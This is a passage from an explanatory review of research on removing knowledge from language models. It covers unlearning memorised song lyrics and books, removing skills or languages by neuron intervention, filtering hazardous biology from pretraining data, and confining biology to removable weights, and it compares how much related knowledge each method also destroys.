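None of the models forgot selectively. When the forget set was the searched texts, Llama lost more of the works it was supposed to keep than of the requested ones. Using the exact passages removed nearly all recitation of the requested works, but also at least 72% of recitation of the works meant to be kept. Two other search methods gave results similar to those of the method in the table. The forget sets differed in size, and larger ones meant more training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their content.

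Jha and colleagues suggest that different works depend on shared text. Spans from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one collection, and copies of the lyrics appear even in a Python file and a restaurant review. Their measure of recitation may also contribute, because small losses add up over a passage, as in other tests of memorised text. With roughly 25 tokens in 100 characters, a drop in the probability of each correct token from 90% to 75% is enough to put a passage below the cut-off.

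The models lost exact wording much more easily than factual knowledge of the same works. Accuracy on questions about the works' content fell by only 1 to 6 points, except in Qwen. In the three models that received another method, UNDIAL, training on the exact passages removed all recitation of the requested works and 84% of recitation of the others, without lowering the average score on general tests. RMU with the same passages lowered Llama's score on those tests by almost 16 points. Models can therefore lose knowledge of exact wording before general abilities, but they can also lose the wording of works that nobody asked to remove.

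### Removing skills and languages

A skill such as programming is broader than a field of facts, and other skills may depend on it. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove school mathematics, Python programming or one of seven languages without retraining the model.

Their method, Neuron Adjust, compares each neuron's typical activity on the skill to forget with its activity on a skill to keep. While the model runs, it shifts activity that resembles the unwanted skill towards the range for the skill to keep. This removed English, Spanish or Hindi from a Llama model with fairly little harm to the other languages. But when the researchers targeted German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, the model also became significantly worse at at least one language it was supposed to keep. They suggest that these languages rely on some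 of the same neurons.

Pruning separated the skills even less well. When the researchers deleted neurons to remove programming but keep mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons. It lost general language ability at the same time as programming, or earlier.

Their other method, Key Space Detection, was far more selective. It records the region where the model's activity falls when it reads, say, mathematics problems. If a later question falls in that region, the system stops and replies "Your query is not valid." Performance on most targeted skills dropped by over 80%, while performance on other skills and MMLU dropped by less than 10%. But the weights do not change, so the model still has the skill and the system only blocks its use. Python exercises and school mathematics problems are also easy to tell apart. The researchers acknowledge that separating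 closely dependent skills would require finer analysis. Separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology is a problem of this kind.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

If a model never reads about a dangerous subject, nobody has to separate that subject from related ones afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text. A filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the text for the final phase. In the milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase and kept about half of them. They replaced what they removed, so all the models trained on the same amount of text.

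On the version of WMDP without visible options, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Circuit breaking removed slightly more of the models' ability on multiple-choice questions than filtering did. Filtering caused no apparent loss in abilities unrelated to biology, and checking the text took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The larger drawback is that the developer must choose what to exclude before training begins.

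The effect on the most closely related subjects is less clear. The tests of general knowledge covered 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, and a separate test covered school and college biology. Neither included virology, because its questions overlap too much with the hazardous ones. Some loss in these related subjects seems likely, since filters also remove a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

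The two approaches also leave different kinds of gap. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, but the models with circuit breaking could not. Filtering leaves a model without the facts, while circuit breaking impairs its handling of the subject itself, which is closer to an access deficit. Knowledge suppressed after training can also return with further training, usually much sooner than a filtered model can learn it.

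### Confining biology to removable weights

Filtering always misses some of the unwanted text. Shilov and colleagues studied selective gradient masking, a method that tolerates such mistakes. They trained a model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology (one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units). Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

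Knowledge from unlabelled text about the unwanted subject also tends to end up in the reserved weights, because the network already uses them for that subject. The researchers measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. A model trained on filtered data would learn from all the Spanish that the filter missed.

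On Wikipedia, they compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment:

| Method | Biology removed | Loss in medicine, chemistry and environment | Effect on other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | Least | Least | Slight gain |
| Strict filter | More | Most | Slight gain |
| Reserved weights | Most | In between | Slight loss |

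The filters improved performance on other subjects because more of the models' training was on those subjects. The slight loss with reserved weights was equivalent to the loss from training an ordinary model with about 5% less computation.

Even the weak filter made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained on everything, although it removed no articles in those categories. Evidently, models learn some of what they know about these subjects from biology articles, so any method of removing biology knowledge, however precise, will also cause some loss in neighbouring subjects.

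These results come from a model with 254 million parameters, which is too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the researchers measured how well it predicted text. They also removed all of biology, which made up 3.7% of the training text. Removing only dangerous virology would require labels that distinguish it from ordinary virology, and the reserved weights might still absorb both.

A developer might be able to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move this knowledge into new experts added to a mixture-of-experts model. Hazardous texts train only the new experts and the routers, while general texts train the original experts with the new ones switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is expected to decay because training no longer reinforces it, and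 the developer can then remove the new experts.

Separating subjects during training also reduces the damage that ordinary unlearning does to other knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, using gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of the training. They left the reserved weights in place so that the models would differ only in how far biology overlapped with everything else. They applied the same three unlearning methods to each model and compared the results at the same loss of biology knowledge. Under RMU and a second method, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model with the most. Under the third method, they lost about three quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error.

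This is the most direct evidence that shared representations cause collateral damage, although gradient masking may have changed the models in other ways. Unlearning still damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment more than knowledge of distant subjects. None of the unlearning methods used text from these fields to protect them, and with RMU it was unclear whether less overlap helped these fields.
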